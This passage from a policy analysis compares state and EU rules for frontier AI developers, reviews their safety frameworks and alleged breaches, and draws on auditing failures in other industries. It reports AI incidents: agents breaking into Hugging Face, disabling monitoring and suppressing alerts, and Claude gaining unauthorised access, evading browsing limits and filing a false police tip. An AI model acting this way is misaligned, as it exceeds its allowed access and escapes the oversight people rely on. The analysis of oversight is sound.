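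The listed criteria do not specify how much danger is too much, and a developer could apparently satisfy the duty to define thresholds by choosing one that no model will reach for years. Meat plants also set their own limits under HACCP, but federal inspectors can later find a plan inadequate. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a framework does not comply with the Act, but a framework may comply simply by describing the developer's approach to each topic, even if that approach is weak.

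The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten matters. This wording gives officials somewhat better grounds for rejecting a vague document. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, charges developers for its running costs, and lets it write further rules. The office could therefore tighten the requirements as it gains experience, as the US pipeline regulator did.

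All three states require the developer to comply with its own framework. An AI developer that promises a safeguard and omits it can be fined, whereas a Massachusetts factory faces no penalty for not carrying out its toxics plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the states penalise both the failure to plan and the failure to carry out the plan. This gives a cautious developer's lawyers a reason to promise less in the framework.

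A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state laws do not expressly require it to publish the change before acting on it. A developer could raise a danger threshold on 1 March, release a model that exceeds the old threshold on 8 March, and publish the change and its justification on 30 March. Customers, journalists and the developer's own staff could still object, and fear of this may deter some changes.

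The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, none of the laws requires chief executives to sign personal certifications or threatens them with prison for signing false ones.

California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's Act has no equivalent provision. Employees may be the best source of information about a model the public has never used, much as Norway's safety delegates know about faults inspectors miss.

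### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to have a yearly audit by a third party with access to expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

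The auditor gets the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's planning and publication duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, for example whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

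The audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. It is less likely to help if the developer fully followed a weak framework, because the auditor does not have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The EU's duties and the voluntary code

The AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which is only a few lines long.

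Most of the detail on developers' binding duties is in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Developers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, which calls for much more specific planning than the state laws do. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and justify its criteria for acceptable risk. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

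Before release, the signatory writes a Model Report that explains this judgement and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The report resembles a safety case, except that the signatory can release the model once it has sent the report, without waiting for a regulator to accept it. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter version in the meantime.

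The code also bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from running the research or product work that creates it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates the code's provisions on responsibility for risk to best practice in other safety-critical industries. A separate risk executive is more likely to object to a rushed release, though the objection will have an effect only if the company's leaders listen.

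CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's minimum standard for managing risk went far beyond industry practice at the time. The standard's weakness is that developers still set the initial criteria for what counts as "acceptable" risk. The Commission can challenge those criteria, but only if its staff have the time and knowledge.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to enforce the Act as a whole. If the unit that evaluates models is the safety unit, it had about a third of the staff they thought it needed.

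The AI Office has started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Help with a biological weapon, from first test to incident report

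Suppose a large developer is preparing to release a model that might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer can't dismiss this hazard at the outset the way Boar's Head dismissed *Listeria* by rating it as unlikely. The state laws name biological weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU code lists them among the risks that every signatory must assess. A signatory must also write scenarios, such as one in which a single person with a little laboratory training uses the model to plan each step of making the weapon.

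The developer then has to measure how much the model helps. It might recruit 120 people without laboratory training, give half of them the model, and ask everyone to plan a harmless procedure that takes similar skill. Suppose 12 of the 60 people without the model succeed (20%), along with 21 of the 60 who have it (35%). The model's benefit is:

35% − 20% = 15 percentage points

If the developer's framework sets the danger threshold at 20 points, the model is below it. But with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the true figure could well be above the threshold.

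The state laws let the developer decide how to handle that uncertainty. The EU code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the test, including the chance that testers missed some of what the model can do. Testers must try at least as hard as a plausible attacker would, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A signatory must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe.

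Suppose the developer decides to treat the model as dangerous and adds a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens. Under the code, it must check whether determined users can bypass the filter and then reassess the risk. If it still judges the risk unacceptable, it may not release the model. If it judges the risk acceptable, it sends the AI Office its reasons and the test results.

In California, a developer may release a model if the release is consistent with the developer's own framework. By the day of release, it must publish summaries of its risk assessment, the results of that assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The same will apply in New York from January 2027. Illinois will require a similar report, but developers there will not need to have a framework until 2028.

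Suppose that six months later the police arrest a man who used the model to plan an attack, before he has hurt anyone. The developer probably doesn't have to report this in any of the three states. Their laws define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

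The EU code treats the foiled attack as a near miss. The code may not require an immediate incident report, but if the attack undermines the developer's argument that the model is safe, the developer must revise the Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. US chemical plants face a stricter rule and must start investigating a serious near miss within 48 hours.

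If the man had carried out the attack and killed 60 people, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days of discovering the incident. New York and Illinois would allow 72 hours, and the EU code would allow ten days from when the developer learned of its model's involvement. The code also calls for much more information than New York does, including updates at least every four weeks and a final report on the root cause. An attack that killed three people would fall under the EU code but might not fall under the state laws, where catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

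The difference is just as large for theft. If criminals copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, an EU signatory would have to report the breach within five days. The state laws would require a report only if the theft led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, when it would be too late for officials to prevent that harm.

### Planning duties, disclosure duties and bans

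The duty to write and follow a framework is management-based regulation in all three states. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate risk is too, and the code describes how developers should plan for it.

Much of what else the state laws require is disclosure: developers must publish reports about new models and report confidentially to officials on incidents and on risks from internal use. Summaries of the internal risks are normally due every three months. In California the developer can set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

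Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers disclose more to the regulator and less to the public than under California's SB 53. Signatories send the AI Office their full frameworks but have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets and security details. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the Act does not generally require them to send it to the state.

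Outright bans are rare. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March 2026 amendment dropped that prohibition. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the developer's name, address, owners and contacts.

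The EU has the strongest power to intervene. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine. The state laws give their agencies no comparable power over a dangerous model.

### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts published in June 2025. Newsom had convened the group after vetoing an earlier, stricter AI bill. Like management-based regulation, the report's "trust but verify" approach starts from the problem that companies know more about what they make than the government does. The state therefore lets AI developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that outsiders can check.

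In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this approach into practice. It describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong practice, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies produce evidence now could help legislators write better rules later. Nash made a similar argument for using planning rules on nanomaterials.

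Singer and colleagues want California to do three main things:

- build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims
- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve itself very quickly

They also argue that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years.

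The gaps in the definition of a critical safety incident support their second recommendation. If a foiled attack or a stolen model goes unreported, the state loses the kind of early warning that near misses provide in the chemical and offshore industries. Their third recommendation concerns models that a developer might use for months before releasing them. California learns about those models mainly from the developer's own summary of its internal risk assessments.

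SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives California incident reports, internal risk summaries and information from whistleblowers, but it doesn't provide for inspectors or give the state power to test models. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, not a finished system. Several contributors have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

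The public will also learn little from the incident reports. All three states exempt them from public records laws and promise yearly summaries with the names removed. California's first is due by 1 January 2027. The summaries may be too short to reveal a pattern, because there are only a few large developers and the definition of an incident excludes most near misses.

The EU has a similar problem despite its stronger powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers only days after the break-in.

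### The federal position

Congress has not passed a comparable law, and much of the federal debate has been about whether to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them. The order could not repeal a state law by itself.

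The three state frontier AI laws use nearly the same definitions and list the same ten topics, so a developer could probably use one framework for all of them. Supporters of a single national law can still point to the burden of dealing with several agencies and deadlines, and Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing a substitute, developers would no longer be legally required to follow their plans in the United States.

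The state laws already make some allowance for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept compliance with federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. Illinois also requires any federal substitute to include equivalent third-party audits.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond the state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules its competitors face, but it would be subject to the same restrictions.

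A power to block training would bring American AI regulation closer to Britain's offshore system. It would also apply earlier than duties tied to a model's release, which matters if a model is dangerous while only its developer is using it. The government would need specialists who could judge a risk assessment before training had produced a model to test.

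## How AI developers have kept to their own safety plans

Frontier developers began writing safety frameworks about two years before any law required one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

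### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer considers a model dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. METR checked the twelve for nine elements:

| Element | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| **Capability thresholds** | 9 |
| **Security against theft of model weights** | 11 |
| **Safeguards on released models** | 12 |
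| **Conditions for halting a release** | 9 |
| **Conditions for halting development** | 8 |
| **Tests that bring out a model's full abilities** | 7 |
| **Timing of tests** | 9 |
| **Internal or outside oversight** | 12 |
| **A process for updating the framework** | 12 |

The counts show whether a company's plan covers a topic, not how strict the plan is. All twelve companies promise some safeguards, but three set no threshold for when a model needs them. Five do not commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing, and a dangerous model can score below any threshold if the test is weak.

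### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic's 2025 framework had a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic then had to apply AI Safety Level 3, a set of measures to make the model's weights harder to steal and to make it harder for users to get help with these weapons.

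Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 under the framework before releasing it in May 2025, as its *System Card* (2025) describes. From the results, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this reasoning in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that if a model might soon need the safeguards, it should have them now.

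OpenAI's framework has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

Anthropic followed its safety plan for Claude Opus 4 even though this cost money and risked annoying some customers. But it also chose the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results.

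### Revisions from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2023** | Anthropic | Promises to pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place | First framework |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Conditional on rivals |
| **August 2025** | xAI | Replaces a draft that consisted largely of placeholders | First full framework, about six months late |
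| **September 2025** | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation and covers more risks from models that resist control | Tightened |
| **February 2026** | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Loosened |
| **May 2026** | OpenAI | Adds a separate framework for legal compliance, with risk tiers | New duties alongside the old framework |

OpenAI justified the 2025 change by arguing that a rival's unprotected model would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer adopted the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

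Google DeepMind said it revised its safety plan because models might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

Anthropic's revision was the most significant because it weakened the industry's strongest promise to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME also reported that the new version promises a delay only if Anthropic considers itself the leader in AI and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

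Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original framework, gave a different reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. German banks under similar pressure underestimated their risks. If Karnofsky is right, a framework without a duty to pause could produce more honest risk assessments, as Massachusetts may have got more honest plans by not requiring factories to carry them out. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. But without that duty, a company can report a serious risk accurately and carry on.

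Anthropic also wrote a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stronger rules, describes it as much less detailed than the company's main framework, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic can be fined for breaking the second document but not the main one. Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict this response from a firm that can be penalized for not carrying out its plan.

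### Disputes over whether companies followed their plans

Several alleged breaches depend on what a company meant by its own words. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them, which would violate SB 53.

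Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in its tests. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. It had explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

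Google and xAI have also defended releases by arguing that a rule did not apply. xAI's framework barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

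Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by the existing evaluations, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google has not confirmed this in the replies she quotes.

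A second SB 53 complaint is less open to interpretation. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project points out that the older framework does not cover loss of control.

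OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, and whether that would breach the framework depends on its exact terms. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the fine would be about $4 for every $1 million the company is worth.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not said whether he is investigating either complaint. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Both complaints are a watchdog's allegations, which no court or regulator has confirmed. Because the group can compare only what companies publish, a developer that publishes less may attract fewer complaints.

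### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised more serious questions about whether the company was following its own rules. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control, but it had switched off or removed some safeguards for testing. It learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, which, according to KQED, had detected and shut down the intrusion itself.

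Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and withheld information from his investigators. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, which could cost the company far more than an SB 53 fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

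OpenAI announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

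The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September the company had published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The two figures may count different things, and many of the 80 cases may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell without a description of each one.

### Anthropic's searches for incidents

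Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July 2026, disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering material for METR noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case dating from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

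The wider search is much better evidence than the first search, although it depends on an Anthropic model to recognise misconduct by Anthropic models. Sharing records with an outside group also helped before the group reported anything, because preparing them exposed the gap.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The check might not stop a model that misuses access it is supposed to have, which is what happened in Philadelphia.

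On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, falsely suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The list of forbidden actions was incomplete, as a hazard analysis is when it omits a hazard.

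The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police first learned of it from Anthropic, on the Wednesday before the company published its account. That Wednesday was 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. Police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

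Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) also describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing restrictions to reach paid data and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It said it was changing its training and had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

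The state laws probably did not require Anthropic to report the false tip, since it hurt nobody. Voluntary reports like this one are valuable for the same reason as near-miss reports in a refinery, but publishing them is risky for the company. Bonta's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own October report that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Using such admissions in court may be justified, but it gives other companies' lawyers a reason to advise silence, as with reports of weak accounting controls.

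### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check that a framework exists and compare its versions. They can check much less about whether a developer followed it:

| Promise | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|
| **Publish a risk rating for each model** | Whether the rating appears |
| **Test a model before release** | The developer's summary of the tests |
| **Block dangerous requests** | How a released model responds when outsiders try to get past the safeguards |
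| **Protect the weights from theft** | Very little, unless someone discloses a breach |
| **Monitor agents inside the company** | What the company or an invited reviewer publishes |
| **Report incidents** | Reported incidents, and others that a victim or employee reveals |

Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, which found that it was still uncertain how well these frameworks work and that few outsiders had assessed compliance. The public record therefore contains much better evidence that companies wrote plans than that they followed them. Its information about failures comes mostly from what companies chose to disclose, and nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents are missing.

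A developer's promise to pause if its models reach a threshold is especially hard to verify. If the developer never pauses, its models may never have reached the threshold, or it may not have tested them rigorously enough to find out.

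## Who checks the plan: outside auditors across the cases

An outside auditor with access to an AI developer's test records and staff could check many of the promises that the public cannot. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028. US offshore operators already need an outside audit every three years, and larger public companies need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. In each case the firm chooses and pays the auditor, so the regulator has to oversee both the firm and the auditor.

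### What honesty can cost an auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from inspecting a chemical plant and expects to keep the work for ten years. One day it finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault and the plant switches to a more lenient auditor, it loses about $500,000. If it keeps quiet, there is perhaps a 5% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $2 million in penalties and lost clients. The expected cost of keeping quiet is:

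0.05 × $2 million = $100,000

An honest report costs the auditor five times as much as a dishonest one. A regulator could make honesty the less expensive choice by raising the chance of detection above 25% or the penalty above $10 million. It could also take away the plant's power to replace the auditor, and then even a 5% chance of detection would be enough.

An auditor can please a client without lying by announcing visits in advance, keeping them short, and using a checklist that omits the most awkward questions. Reputation offers some protection, since a certificate from an auditor known to be lax is worth little, but customers often can't tell a lax auditor from a strict one until something goes wrong.

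### High marks for a peanut plant and a melon farm

In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America caused a *Salmonella* outbreak with more than 700 confirmed illnesses and nine deaths. Much of the contaminated food came from the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia. A private auditor, AIB International, had rated the plant "superior" in March 2008. The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. Large food manufacturers relied on the result.

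After the outbreak, federal inspectors found mould, cockroaches and gaps in the roof. They also found that the company had shipped products after its own tests detected *Salmonella*. An honest auditor might have missed those tests, because the company was hiding them, but would have noticed the state of the building. Nestlé, a potential customer, had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in earlier years and decided not to buy. Those auditors worked for a buyer that would suffer if the peanuts were contaminated.

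The 2011 *Listeria* outbreak at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, killed 33 people. The farm had recently installed second-hand washing equipment that was designed for potatoes and hard to clean, and had stopped putting disinfectant in the wash water. In late July, just before the first illnesses, a private auditor noted on the first page of the audit report that the water contained no disinfectant, but still gave the farm 96% and another "superior" rating.

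Congressional investigators found that the auditing companies saw their job as comparing farms with baseline industry practice, not best practice. So the Jensen Farms audit failed partly because its standard was weak. An auditor who faithfully applies a weak standard will pass a dangerous firm, and the Illinois audit has the same problem.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged the accounts therefore risked the consulting fees as well. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

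Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide annual revenue of about $9 billion. The firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from angering a client. But the Houston partners who ran the Enron account had built their careers on it, and they made most of the decisions.

Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents once they learned of the SEC's inquiry. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

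The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, cites Andersen in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as proof that auditors risk their reputations. Andersen's collapse shows that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, but the firm approved Enron's accounts despite that risk. The collapse also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, which makes it harder for a government to threaten to close another one.

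### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

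| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who pays** | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed rate |
| **Who re-checks** | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, who repeat a random sample of the readings |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | Higher pay in the second year for auditors whose readings match the re-checks |

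The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them chose a number that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a pollution reading as within the legal limit when it was not. The same auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the new system than at the other plants. They knew how to measure pollution, and their honesty depended on who paid them and who might check their work.

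Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest average effect. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true readings. Firms have little reason to change after an honest audit if nobody acts on the results.

The plants that faced the new rules were chosen at random, so this is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show whether assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or re-checking their work mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to re-check than a safety plan, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number.

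### How corporate auditing changed after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act still lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, but it includes rules meant to reduce the conflict of interest. An auditor may no longer keep a client's books, design its financial systems or do most other consulting, although it can give tax advice if the board's audit committee agrees. Rice and Weber found that companies paying larger non-audit fees were less likely to report weak controls, which supports this restriction. The audit committee, made up of independent directors, now hires the auditor, so the finance chief alone cannot dismiss one who asks difficult questions.

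The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. The new partner has less reason to defend old decisions but usually belongs to the same firm, which may have had the client for decades and wants to keep it. The European Union also generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, or later if they meet certain conditions.

The biggest change was a new body to check the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and review the evidence behind them. The board can fine auditors or bar them from the work. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for the board, and the SEC oversees it.

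PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Such a deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

These figures can't show whether inspection improves auditing, but some countries have refused to let the board's inspectors in, so auditors who can be inspected can be compared with those who can't. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect reported more material weaknesses, and more often warned that a client might not survive, than auditors it couldn't inspect. The countries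 that refused may differ in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat.

Re-checks work only if auditors can't predict them. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

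The board has also become politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules on budget bills kept the measure out of the final law. The board's chair left that July at the SEC chairman's request, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9%, to $362 million. The smaller board can still inspect audits, but it now looks less independent of the administration in power.

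### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes outside audits of frontier developers. Auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's safety claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the market they propose, though they also know what the work involves.

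Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Now |
| **2. Moderate** | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
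| **3. High** | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any area that causes concern | Not yet |
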